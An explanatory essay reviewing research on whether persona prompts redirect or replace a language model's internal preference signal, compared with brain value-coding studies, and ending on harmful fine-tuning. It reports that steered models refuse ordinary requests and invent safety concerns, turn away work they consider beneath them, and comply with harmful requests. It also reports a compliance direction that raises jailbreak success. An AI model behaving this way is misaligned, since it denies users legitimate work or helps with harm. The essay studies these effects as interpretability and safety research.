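Gilg and colleagues also tested the effect of harm by itself. They had a language model rewrite 500 harmful requests as harmless ones on the same topics. They then supplied a reply that fulfilled each request and measured the preference vector's score at the end of the reply. Under the Assistant, the harmful version scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless one on average, but under Kross it scored 1.15 points higher.

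Redirection predicts a reversal like this, but Kross's gap is only about a quarter the size of the Assistant's.

To see whether the wording of the conversation could produce the reversal, the researchers ran the same test on a probe trained on their text encoder's output. Its gap shrank by about two thirds, from −3.23 under the Assistant to −1.01 under Kross, but did not change sign. The encoder can register a persona prompt, since its scores for true and false statements swapped places when the prompt ordered the model to lie. Aura's prompt, which has nothing to do with harm, narrowed Gemma's gap without reversing it. Some of the narrowing under Kross may therefore come from having any persona prompt at all, and only the reversal is specific to him.

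The reversal appears only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. The gap shrinks towards zero at the end of the user's message in both Gemma and Qwen-3.5-122B, and at the end of the reply in Qwen, but harmful requests still score slightly lower in all three cases.

This is a serious limit, because the transfer test also takes its readings at the end of the user's message. By then Gemma has read the whole request, and Kross's choices show that he favours harmful requests, yet these still score slightly lower than harmless ones on the Assistant's vector. Something other than this reading must account for much of his preference for harmful requests. That probably also explains why the probe predicts his utilities so poorly.

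Because the reversal appears at the end of a reply, it could instead reflect whether the reply was in character, which the model can register by then. A phishing email is out of character for the Assistant and a helpful explanation is out of character for Kross, so a signal that tracked this would reverse in the same way. The truth results are evidence that this explanation is incomplete. When Gemma played a compulsive liar and a user asked it to say a statement, the vector scored false statements above true ones before Gemma replied. The separation went from 1.9 standard deviations in favour of true statements to 1.84 in favour of false ones. But the encoder can also reverse on truth, so these results are weaker evidence for an evaluative signal than the harm result.

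Qwen's preference direction followed changes in political persona better than Gemma's did. Gilg and colleagues turned survey questions into first-person statements and told each model that it was a Democrat or a Republican. Qwen's scores for left-wing and right-wing statements swapped when the prompt changed party. Gemma's scores for the two kinds of statement were far apart when it was told it was a Democrat, but almost the same when it was told it was a Republican. So Qwen's preference direction can follow a change of character, even though it doesn't fully follow the change to a cruel one.

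### Steering each character

The strongest evidence for a shared signal comes from steering. The researchers repeated their two-task experiment at layer 23 with the Assistant's vector, pushing one task up and the other down, while Gemma played each of the six characters. The average probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.05 at the strongest negative push to about 0.95 at the strongest positive one. The change was at least 0.81 for every character. Pushing only one task had about half the effect.

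Under a reversed readout, Kross's probability should instead have fallen from about 0.95 to about 0.05. A narrower version, in which later layers flip the score only for harmful tasks, also fails, because positive steering still made him more likely to choose the steered task when one or both tasks were harmful. An earlier layer might flip the sign before layer 23, but then the signal at layer 23 would already reflect Kross's preferences, which is redirection.

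Replacement fits the results less badly. In its pure form, Kross's readout is at right angles to the Assistant's, so steering along the Assistant's vector should have had no effect on him. But if the two readouts overlap a little, a large enough push along one could still move the other. The pushes here were strong enough to take almost every character to the ceiling, so they can't show how large the overlap is. A better test would find the smallest push along the Assistant's vector that changes Kross's choice, and compare it with the smallest push needed along a vector fitted to Kross.

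Each character could instead have its own evaluator, with all the evaluators feeding a common "choose this one" signal. Steering that signal would control every character's choices even if they shared no evaluator. Gilg and colleagues trained the vector on tasks shown one at a time, with no choice to make, which counts against this explanation for the Assistant. For Kross, the evidence from single tasks is the correlation of 0.243.

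The results for pairs of harmless tasks fit redirection especially well. When one of the two tasks got a positive push, the Assistant picked it only about half the time, probably because it already rates harmless tasks highly. Kross should rate them lower, which leaves more room for a push to raise their ratings. Under his prompt, the same kind of push made Gemma choose the steered task more than 70% of the time. When both tasks were harmful, the characters responded to the push in nearly the same way.

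### Steering an open conversation

Steering along the preference direction on every word of a conversation moved characters in different ways, which shouldn't happen if the direction had fixed content, such as kindness or cruelty. Gilg and colleagues had a language model rate the replies for evilness without telling it which ones they had steered. On questions that asked the model to reflect on itself, steering at 3% of the activation norm raised Kross's average rating from 3.14 to 4.9. The Assistant's rating stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, at every strength. Positive steering also made the contrarian more contrarian, while negative steering moved Kross towards the Assistant's voice.

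This is good evidence that the direction has no fixed moral content, but weaker evidence that steering makes an existing villain crueller. When asked what makes a meaningful life, Gemma with the Kross prompt and no steering refused to play the part and praised empathy and growth. With a 5% push, it spoke of betrayal and said that "the screams are the best part". An average rating of 3.14 could come from a mildly evil character or from a mixture of refusals rated near 1 and fully villainous answers rated near 5. If it is a mixture, steering may only change how often Gemma accepts the role.

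The same issue affects harmful requests. With the Kross prompt alone, Gemma complied with none of them. A 3% push raised compliance to 95%, compared with 45% for the Assistant with the same push. Gilg and colleagues attribute the extra compliance to the stronger persona. But Gemma's refusal of every harmful request under the prompt alone suggests that it only partly adopted the villain persona, which may explain some of the weak results for Kross.

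### Is the direction tracking obedience?

A sceptic could explain much of this without an evaluator. The direction might represent how strongly the model follows its instructions. Increasing it in open-ended steering would then make the model more evil under Kross's prompt and more like the ordinary Assistant with no persona prompt, which is what Gilg and colleagues found.

The researchers' main reply uses pairs of one harmful and one harmless task. If steering made Kross more obedient, it should move him towards the harmful task whichever task they steered. Instead, when they steered the harmless task, he chose it against his instructions, almost every time at the strongest setting.

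Steering with no persona prompt also produced behaviour that is hard to describe as obedience. At −5%, Gemma refused ordinary requests and invented safety concerns. At +5%, it talked about its own preferences and turned away work it considered beneath it, although a model that had simply become more obedient would have no reason to turn work away. Its rating of its willingness to help, on a scale from 1 to 10, went from 0 to 12.

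These replies address a single, general obedience signal, but they don't rule out a separate signal for each task that marks it as the one the character is supposed to do. Steering the words of the harmless task would raise that task's signal, and Kross would choose it. For the Assistant, what it favours and what it is supposed to do are nearly the same. To separate them, researchers would need a character who dislikes the tasks its instructions require.

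#### Intrinsic and prompted values

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found a direction that does seem to track compliance. They studied the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, achievement and power, mainly in small Qwen and Llama models. For each value, they collected answers to real user questions under two conditions, one with no system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) and one with a prompt telling the model to hold that value. They call the first kind of expression intrinsic and the second prompted. In each condition, the value's vector is

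*v* = (average activation over answers that express the value) − (average over answers that don't)

The intrinsic and prompted vectors for the same value pointed in partly similar directions at every layer. Steering with either one made Qwen2.5-7B endorse the value more strongly in a standard questionnaire. The average increase across five languages, on a 6-point scale, was 1.74 points with the intrinsic vector and 2.21 with the prompted vector.

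To measure what each vector contributed on its own, the researchers removed the part of it that lay along the other. The remainder of the intrinsic vector raised questionnaire scores by 0.47, while the remainder of the prompted vector raised them by 1.62. In free-form answers, scored out of 10, the two remainders had about the same effect (0.48 and 0.52). So the prompted vector's extra strength shows up mostly when the model has to choose from fixed options on a questionnaire.

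The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors was similar for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.476 between the differences for any two values. A component that is the same for benevolence and power can't represent either of them. Han, Lim and colleagues suspected that this shared component represents following the prompt, and tested this with harmful requests and system prompts that encouraged the model to answer. Steering along the average difference raised the success rate of these attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 13.3% to 97.2% on one test set, and from 23.8% to 90.4% on another. It also improved compliance with instructions about grammatical gender in translation, which are unrelated to values.

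These vectors represent what the model values, whereas an evaluative signal represents how favourable something is. The study therefore doesn't test for a shared evaluator, but it shows that a persona prompt can both change which values the model expresses and activate a general tendency to comply. Positive steering along Gemma's preference vector and steering along the compliance direction both make models answer harmful requests. Measuring the cosine similarity between the two directions in a single model would test the obedience objection more directly than any of the behavioural replies.

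### What the characters don't share

When a probe trained on one persona is applied to another, its predictions still reflect much of the first persona's preferences. Gilg and colleagues examined the 30 combinations in which neither persona was the Assistant. The probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.674 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on, but only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing, which the probe is supposed to predict.

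Some of that could be legitimate agreement between the two personas. A partial correlation removes it. Write *û* for the predictions, *T* for the utilities of the training persona and *E* for those of the persona being played. The partial correlation is

*r*(*û*, *T* | *E*) = [ *r*(*û*, *T*) − *r*(*û*, *E*) *r*(*T*, *E*) ] / √[ (1 − *r*(*û*, *E*)²)(1 − *r*(*T*, *E*)²) ]

With average values of 0.674 and 0.43 and an assumed correlation of 0.2 between the two personas, the calculation gives 0.66. The average across the 30 actual combinations was 0.672, so removing the agreement hardly changed the result.

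A probe trained on the mathematician and applied to the slacker gives scores that resemble the mathematician's preferences more than the slacker's. The obvious explanation is that the probe learned to use mathematical content as a sign of a good task, and that content is the same whichever persona reads it. If personas only redirected a shared signal, a probe that read only that signal would not have this bias. Either the probes combine the shared signal with a lot of information describing the task, or each persona uses some mechanisms of its own.

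#### Comparing the weights

The average cosine between two personas' probes is 0.09, and the highest, between the strategist and the mathematician, is 0.31. Two random directions in 5,376 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so the probes overlap, but only slightly.

Gilg and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence of separate mechanisms, because the effect of a probe's weights depends on which activations actually occur. If Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activation vary together, the correlation between the outputs of two probes *a* and *b* is

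*w*ₐᵀ Σ *w*_b / √[ (*w*ₐᵀ Σ *w*ₐ)(*w*_bᵀ Σ *w*_b) ]

The ordinary cosine leaves Σ out, so two probes with a cosine near 0 can still give similar outputs.

The warning is correct, but the low figure is still somewhat informative. The Assistant's own probes from adjacent late layers have cosines of at least 0.8, so fitting doesn't produce random weights. Those cosines are inflated, though, because the probes share their training tasks and adjacent layers have similar activations. Two probes fitted to separate halves of the Assistant's tasks would give a fairer benchmark.

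*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* gives another reason to take differences in direction seriously. It extracts directions for traits such as assertiveness under different persona prompts and finds that they depend substantially on the persona. These differences accompany differences in how steering changes behaviour and in how well probes work, so they are not just artifacts of fitting. However, the paper studies traits rather than preferences.

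#### More than one direction

Preferences also change along more than one direction when the character changes. Gilg and colleagues tested the preference vector and the next two probes from their repeated-removal experiment on about twenty persona prompts. The second probe did almost as well as the preference vector, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. The third probe averaged about 0.50 on characters with positive interests, but only 0.16 on prompts that explicitly inverted the model's usual preferences.

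The second direction doesn't carry over to new topics as the first does, but it also changes with the character, so a persona alters at least two separate signals. The third direction follows a change of interests but not an inversion of them. A villain persona could therefore redirect some of the signals behind the Assistant's choices and leave others mostly unchanged.

In their abstract, Gilg and colleagues describe the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". In the body of the paper, they conclude more cautiously that personas reuse some of the same representations but don't all rely on exactly the same mechanism. The cautious wording fits the results better. "Largely shared" reasonably describes the steering experiments on Gemma, but not the finding that a probe explains 6% of Kross's preferences.

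### Looking for the Assistant underneath

Since the predictions are biased towards the training persona, they might also be biased towards a hidden agent that is present whichever character is speaking. The Assistant is the natural candidate. In the same 30 combinations, the predictions had a partial correlation of 0.293 with the Assistant's utilities, controlling for those of the persona being played. That is less than half the figure for the training persona, and some correlation is expected because the Assistant's preferences are close to the group average.

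In their test for a hidden agent, Gilg and colleagues therefore removed the training persona's utilities as well. The mathematician scored slightly higher than the Assistant, Aura and the strategist scored about the same as the Assistant, and only Kross had a negative result. No persona stood out in the way a hidden agent should have.

Other traces of the Assistant do survive in role-play. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) looked for them in Gemma-3-4B with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, are often easier to interpret than single neurons. The researchers collected 42,500 short responses in which the model spoke as the Assistant, played a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy, or wrote a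 story about characters. They kept a few hundred features that were often active and whose activity differed between these settings, then steered each one to see what it did.

A few features made other characters behave like the Assistant, for example by offering help or comforting the user. Features for the Assistant's traits were active, on average, in 82% of the Assistant's responses and 57% of the role-played ones. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of responses from every persona, including the dog. An early feature for being an artificial system was active in 47% to 99% of responses, depending on the character. Nearly all of these features were active at most 2.2% of the time in stories.

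Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played persona keeps a core of the Assistant and adds material of its own, while a character in a story lacks that core. The added material includes what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model speaks as the character instead of describing how it would play the part. One feature associated with this mode was active in 8% of the Assistant's responses and at least 90% of each persona's. Suppressing this feature and a second one restored the Assistant's usual manner.

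The number of features common to the Assistant and all four personas fell from 24 at layer 9 to 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22, out of the model's 34 layers, while features for particular subjects and styles, such as "teacher" or "childlike", became more common. In the larger Gemma, the transfer of preferences between personas stayed about the same across the middle and later layers. If the two models are organised alike, the features that make characters sound different don't seem to interfere much with what their preferences have in common.

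The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether the Assistant persists beneath other characters. A janitor who offers help and comforts people can still have his own ranking of tasks. Also, none of the four characters in the feature study was cruel, and a villain might keep less of the Assistant's core. Gemma's refusals under the Kross prompt suggest that Kross keeps some of it. The Assistant's values plainly determined those replies, even though the probes detected no special trace of its preferences across the other characters.

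The feature study can't show whether the characters share an evaluative signal, because Danilov and colleagues discarded any feature that was active about equally often in all their settings, since it would not help to tell the speakers apart. A shared evaluative signal would probably be active under every character, so this step would have removed it.

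## How brains change value signals with context

A person's preferences can change with hunger, instructions or surroundings, even though the brain stays much the same. Neuroscientists have measured value signals under such changes, and their findings offer a comparison for a network whose personas partly share a preference direction. They found that a signal can change scale while still ranking options the same way, follow the chooser's current goal, or switch from attraction to aversion. A change of scale can't explain how a model that favours helpful tasks comes to favour harmful ones, but the other two changes could.

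### A common scale of value

Anyone choosing between an apple and an orange needs a way to compare them. *Representations of Value in the Brain* describes the standard economic model, in which the chooser places every option on a single scale, called a common currency. If neurons make the decision, some of them should signal value on that scale.

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad looked for such neurons in monkeys that chose between juices in varying amounts. A monkey that takes one drop of grape juice as readily as three drops of apple juice values a drop of grape three times as much as a drop of apple. Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers, researchers find neurons that encode the value of different goods* (2006) reported that they found cells that encode the value of different goods on one scale. The cells are in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobe just above the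 eyes. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis sorts them into three groups. One encodes the value of one juice on offer, another encodes the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and the third encodes which juice it chooses.

Studies of people mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum (deeper in the brain) tracks the subjective value of rewards including money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes.

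Some of the monkey cells are also "menu-invariant". In the example from Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), they would respond to steak the same way whether the alternative was salmon or lobster. This would help keep choices consistent. If one drop of A is worth three of B, and one drop of B is worth two of C, then one drop of A should be worth six of C. If the cells' response to A depended on the alternative, choices could easily break that rule.

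### The same ranking on a different scale

A neuron can only fire so fast, so it can't give every possible value its own distinct rate. Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex deal with this by range adaptation, which means that they spread their firing over whatever range of values is currently on offer. Padoa-Schioppa (2010) summarises 937 responses to offered juices with a simple formula:

rate = *c*₀ + *D* · *V*/Δ*V*

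Here *V* is the value of the offer, Δ*V* is the range of values on offer, *c*₀ is the cell's baseline firing rate and *D* is the span of its firing rates. If a cell has a baseline of 5 spikes per second and a span of 20, an offer worth 2 produces 25 spikes per second when the best offer is worth 2, but only 9 when the best offer is worth 10.

This could cause bad decisions if the decision circuit compared raw firing rates. Suppose grape offers go up to 2 and apple offers up to 10. A grape offer worth 2 would produce 25 spikes per second and an apple offer worth 4 only 13, so the circuit would pick the grape, even though it is worth half as much. But *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the ranges doesn't alter the monkeys' preferences, and concludes that the circuit corrects for the adaptation. In the notation used for personas, the activation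 *x* changes scale and the readout *w* changes to compensate.

*BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* found a similar pattern in people. Participants chose between a fixed immediate payment and a variable delayed one. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and several other regions, the results fit the prediction that activity rises less steeply with value when the delayed payments cover a wider range.

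#### Dividing by the alternatives

Divisive normalisation is another way to rescale. Kenway Louie and colleagues applied it to value signals in the monkey brain in 2011. The response to an option is

*R* = *K* · *V* / (*s* + sum of all *V*)

where *K* sets the maximum response, *s* is a constant, and the sum covers every option on offer, including the one in question. With *K* = 100 and *s* = 10, an option worth 20 has a response of 2000/40 = 50 beside an option worth 10. Beside an option worth 70, its response is 2000/100 = 20.

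The ranking within each set stays the same because every option in the set has the same denominator. The responses are 50 and 25 in the first set, and 20 and 70 in the second. Comparing responses across sets is unreliable, though, because the option worth 10 gets 25 in the first set, while the option worth 20 gets only 20 in the second.

Normalisation can still affect choices if the neurons are noisy. If two options are worth 24 and 16 and a third is worth nothing, the neurons respond to the first two at 48 and 32, a gap of 16. If the third option is worth 14 instead, those responses fall to 37.5 and 25 and the gap shrinks to 12.5, so noise will more often make the second-best option look best. Louie and colleagues reported mistakes of this kind in monkeys and people in 2013.

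It is less clear how much of the brain's value system works this way. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* finds divisive normalisation in that area and shows that it depends on the choice context. But menu-invariant cells in another part of orbitofrontal cortex should not respond to the alternatives at all. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* calls the neural evidence for the formula in the valuation system scant, and finds that the formula poorly describes how people represent the value of options they have learned about. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* defends a broader version that also divides by the value of earlier offers. The disagreement is about the formula, while range adaptation itself has support from both single-cell recordings and human imaging.

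### Signals that follow the goal

Most experiments on value ask people to choose the option they want most. The most rewarding option is then always the one that best fits the instructions, so a brain signal that tracks reward also tracks fit with the instructions. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated the two by sometimes asking people to choose the worst option.

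Thirty people rated consumer products from 0 to 10 and then saw them in sets of four in an fMRI scanner. In one block they picked the product they liked most, and in the other the one they liked least. If someone in the first block picks a product rated 9 when the others average 4, its relative reward and its relative fit with the goal are both +5. If the same person in the second block picks a product rated 1 when the others average 6, its relative reward is −5, but its relative fit with the goal is still +5 because the task is to pick the least-liked product.

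Activity in the value network (the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the lower part of the striatum) increased with relative fit to the goal (coefficient 0.22) but had no detectable relation to relative reward (coefficient −0.03). People chose faster from attractive sets of products when they were looking for the best one and slower when they were looking for the worst. This held in a follow-up where they received one of the products.

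The same network also tracked how rewarding the whole set was, whichever instruction applied (0.21). How much people liked a set was related to their ratings of the products but not to how well the set suited the instruction. So people looking for the worst product had one signal for how well each option served the task and another for how good the products were, and nothing suggests that they came to want the worst product.

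Frömer and colleagues also point out that people are more confident in their choice when an option clearly fits the goal, and that this confidence is pleasant. The signal might therefore reflect confidence. The same problem arose with the value axis in Qwen3-8B, where confidence turned out to be the better explanation.

#### Burning and anchoring

*How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* (Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino, 2021) is the closest neuroscience parallel to training a probe on one persona and testing it on another. Thirty participants imagined they had crashed a cargo plane on a desert island. They rated the usefulness of 120 objects twice, once for starting a signal fire and once for anchoring a boat. A wooden chair is good for burning but useless as an anchor, and a safe is the reverse. Across all objects, the two sets of ratings correlated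 at only 0.12.

The next day, the participants did the tasks in a scanner, switching repeatedly between the two goals. Their choices followed their ratings for the current goal, and their ratings for the other goal had no effect. As they chose, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the difference in usefulness for the current goal. It was unrelated to usefulness for the other goal or to the objects' prices.

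Castegnetti and colleagues then trained a classifier to distinguish useful objects from useless ones using patterns of brain activity recorded under one goal. They tested it on activity recorded under the same goal and under the other goal. Chance accuracy was 50%.

| Region | Tested on the same goal | Tested on the other goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 52.4% | 51.1% |
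| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 54.3% | 50.0% |

The first region looks like redirection. Different objects count as useful under each goal, but the pattern for "useful" stays the same. Because the ratings for the two goals have a low correlation, a classifier that still tracked the old goal would have scored close to chance on the new one. The third region looks like replacement, since its classifier works for the goal it was trained on but fails on the other.

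But these accuracies are very low. The transfer in the first region is statistically significant, but it amounts to two extra correct answers in a hundred, and the difference between the regions is not significant. Each point in an fMRI image also pools many neurons, so separate cells for burning and anchoring could lie side by side and look like one shared code. The comparable test in Gemma uses individual activations and finds much larger effects, so the language-model evidence for a shared code is stronger than the human evidence in this experiment.

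### From aversion to attraction

An animal's response to a cue for salt can reverse. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, they would get a squirt of salt water in the mouth, about three times as strong as seawater. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing.

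One night, after at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, a state the animals had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't increase, and they still ignored the third one, so the drugs had not just made them more interested in levers in general. Several days later, when their salt levels were normal again, their attraction to the salt lever partly reversed.

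Learning can't explain the rats' first approach. If the brain had only stored a negative value for the lever, correcting that value would have taken new prediction errors, which would have required the rats to taste the salt and find it pleasant. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates the lever's value from what the lever predicts and the body's current state. A persona prompt also takes effect immediately, with no change to the network's weights and no experience of the outcome.

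Some changes of state take longer to affect behavior. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* contrasts the salt result with experiments by Dickinson and Balleine, in which animals had to experience an outcome in the new state before they changed how hard they worked for it. The immediate reversal may apply to approaching a cue but not to deliberate actions.

The salt experiment also shows a reversal in behaviour, but not necessarily in a value signal. Robinson and Berridge measured brain activity using Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. Fos rose steeply in several reward-related areas when salt-deficient rats saw the salt lever, most of all in the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum. Salt deficiency alone had a smaller effect. Fos shows that neurons have been active, but not whether they signalled "good" or "bad".

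#### The same injection, opposite effects

Surroundings can also reverse a drug's effect. The review *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes how Reynolds and Berridge injected tiny amounts of DNQX, a drug that blocks one kind of neural signal, into the nucleus accumbens of rats. The drug made the rats eat when injected towards the front and made them fearful when injected towards the back. The zone that produced eating spread backwards when the rats were in a dark, quiet home cage, and the zone that produced fear spread forwards when they were exposed to bright lights and loud rock music. An injection at the same spot in the same rat could therefore cause eating in one setting and fear in the other.

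The effects of a second drug, muscimol, mostly stayed the same when the surroundings changed. So neither the location in the brain nor the context alone determines the result. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, wanting and active fear share some of the same dopamine and accumbens mechanisms, which can make either food or a threat important to the animal.

The counterpart in a language model would be a steering vector that attracts the Assistant to a task and repels a villain from it. Gemma showed no such reversal, but the brain result still means that an intervention's effect may reverse between contexts, so researchers have to test a steering vector under each persona separately.

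#### Pleasure at someone else's pain

The example closest to a cruel persona involves punishment. In *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*, Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2006) had men and women play an economic game with two actors, one of whom played fairly and the other unfairly. They then scanned the volunteers' brains as the volunteers watched both actors receive pain.

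When the fair player was in pain, pain-related areas became active in the volunteers' brains. In men, this response was much weaker for the unfair player, and activity in reward-related areas rose instead. The rise was larger in men who expressed a stronger desire for revenge. In a press release on Newswise, the researchers said that larger studies needed to confirm the difference between the sexes, because physical punishment might have suited the men better than a psychological or financial threat would.

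The men may have enjoyed the unfair player's pain, or the activity may show only that the pain fit their goal. Frömer and colleagues found that activity in some of these areas can follow how well something fits a person's goal, and the pain would fit the goal of a man who wants revenge. Either way, a person's brain can respond to the same event as bad or good depending on who suffers. This is closer to Damien Kross's tastes than the salt example is, although Kross enjoys cruelty to anyone.

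### Do brains compute value at all?

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that brains may not normally compute economic value as a common currency for comparing options. Many things vary along with value in a typical experiment, so brain activity that correlates with value may represent something else. An animal could also learn directly what to do in each situation, without first scoring the options.

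People can also choose by comparing one attribute at a time. Someone deciding between two flats might compare their rents and then their commutes, without giving either flat an overall score. Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024), in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, found that activity in the striatum matched whichever strategy best explained each person's choices. A drug that blocks dopamine made people rely less on their usual strategy. If the striatum carried a pure value signal, its activity shouldn't have differed between people in this way.

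Defenders of the value theory point to cells in the orbitofrontal cortex that respond less to an odour paired with a juice after the animal has drunk its fill of that juice, as *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a 2025 review, recounts. The odour is the same, so the cells can't only be identifying it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, also from 2025, still treats the region as the first stage of the cortex to represent reward value. However, an animal that had learned when to stop drinking could show the same drop in response without any common currency.

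Interventions give a better test, and their results conflict. Electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex changes choices, and *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* takes this as evidence that the value signals there cause choices. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off the lateral orbital area in mice, and the animals' choices between juices became erratic. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found no effect from switching off the medial part. The two experiments targeted different parts of the region, which may account for some of the conflict. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* adds that several other brain areas carry value signals, and that interfering with them also affects decisions.

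Interventions on Gemma's preference vector gave similarly mixed results, since adding it had a large effect but removing it had almost none. Hayden and Niv's doubt also applies to language models, because researchers can fit utilities to any sufficiently consistent set of choices, including choices made by comparing attributes. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a network computes a score. The steering results are better evidence that it does, but only for Gemma.

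### How far the comparison goes

If a persona only rescaled the Assistant's signal, the scores would be related by

score(*t*, *p*) = *a*ₚ · score(*t*, Assistant) + *c*ₚ, with *a*ₚ greater than 0

where *a*ₚ and *c*ₚ are the same for every task. No positive *a*ₚ can change which of two tasks scores higher, so rescaling alone can't produce Kross's preferences. His reversed gap between harmful and harmless requests at the end of a reply would require an *a*ₚ of about −0.25.

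Rescaling might still be part of what a persona prompt does. Gilg and colleagues found that Aura's prompt narrowed the gap without reversing it, in both models and at both points where they measured it. A smaller *a*ₚ would explain this, but so would a real change in Aura's preferences, and the gap alone can't distinguish the two.

Most of the persona results can't settle this because they are correlations. If a probe's scores for three tasks are 1, 2 and 3 under one persona and 10, 20 and 30 under another, both sets have the same correlation with any list of utilities. Cosines between probe weights also don't depend on scale, so a persona could make the whole signal ten times stronger or weaker without changing either measure.

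An experiment modelled on the monkey studies could measure the scale directly. Before each test task, Gemma would read a run of other tasks whose utilities span either a narrow range, say 2 units, or a wide one, say 10. The experimenter would plot the probe's scores for the test tasks against utilities measured earlier without these runs, and compare the slopes. Full range adaptation would make the slope five times as steep after the narrow run as after the wide one, and no adaptation would make the slopes equal. If the slope changed but the model chose between the test tasks as consistently as before, later layers would be correcting for the change, as the monkeys' decision circuit seems to. Repeating this under each persona, with that persona's own utilities, would show how much of a persona's effect is a change of scale.

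Goal dependence is a more promising explanation for Kross. A signal that tracks how well a task fits the current goal would favour harmless tasks when the model plays the Assistant and harmful ones when it plays a villain, and the same readout would work for both. But people who follow an instruction to pick the worst product also have such a signal, and they still like the good products better. A shared goal signal in Gemma would therefore be compatible with redirection, but it would not show that the model, when it plays Kross, represents cruelty as good in any sense beyond fitting the task.

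The choose-the-worst design could also help here. An experimenter could ask the default Assistant which of two tasks it would *least* like to do, and steer one of them upwards along the preference vector. Gemma should pick the steered task less often if the vector represents how much the model favours a task, and more often if it represents fit with the current goal. Berg and Kaiser's valence direction behaved like a signal of liking when they asked which zone a model would rather avoid, but Gemma's responses in that study were too irregular to show whether its preference vector would behave the same way.

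The comparison between brains and models has limits that experiments like these can't remove. Salt appetite depends on hormones and a body that needs sodium, while a persona prompt only adds text. Gemma also processes text from left to right, so its activations on the first of two tasks can't adjust to the second, whereas a monkey can see both offers at once. Any normalisation across the two tasks would have to happen later in the prompt. The rats show that one brain can want what it used to avoid, and the island experiment gives weak evidence that a brain can encode "useful" the same way under two goals. However, the subjects of these experiments changed goals or bodily states but kept their characters, and no study here recorded a person's value signals while that person took on someone else's values.

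## Whether fine-tuning into misalignment redirects the evaluator or replaces it

A persona prompt lasts for one conversation and doesn't change the model's weights. Fine-tuning does, so it could change the evaluator itself as well as the scores it gives particular things. Under the redirection hypothesis of misalignment, it mostly changes the scores. A model could then become harmful while judging and choosing as competently as before, because it would still pick the higher-scoring option, but harmful options would now score higher. Training can partly shift a model's preferences toward a harmless target in this way, as when Qwen3-8B learned to favour words such as "accordion".

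### What to expect after harmful fine-tuning

| Measurement | Redirection | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe on the new model's activations | Predicts the new preferences | Predicts the old preferences, or nothing |
| Steering with the original preference vector | Attracts the model to the steered task, as before | Has little or no effect |
| Size of the change | Small, because only the harmful things have to move | Larger, because a new evaluator has to form |
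| Undoing the change | Takes little training | Takes more training, unless the old evaluator survives unused |

The last two rows give little evidence about whether fine-tuning redirects the evaluator or replaces it, because a small change could do either. Fine-tuning could redirect the evaluator by flipping one sign in a late layer, or replace it by switching the model to a character that it already knew from its training text and that has its own evaluator.

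Fine-tuning may rotate the activations and the readout together, which leaves every score the same but makes a probe trained beforehand useless. For example, the activation (3, 1) and the readout (2, −1) give a score of 5. A quarter turn changes them to (−1, 3) and (1, 2), which still give 5. But the old readout applied to the new activation gives 2×(−1) + (−1)×3 = −5. So if the old probe predicts the new preferences, that is good evidence for redirection, but if it fails, either the evaluator was replaced or its coordinates changed.

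### Two older ideas about inversion

In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that human raters would like. A bug in their code flipped the sign of the reward. The raters were told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text. This showed that a model can pursue the opposite of its intended goal without losing its competence. But the training program calculated the reward outside the network, so the bug didn't invert an evaluator inside GPT-2.

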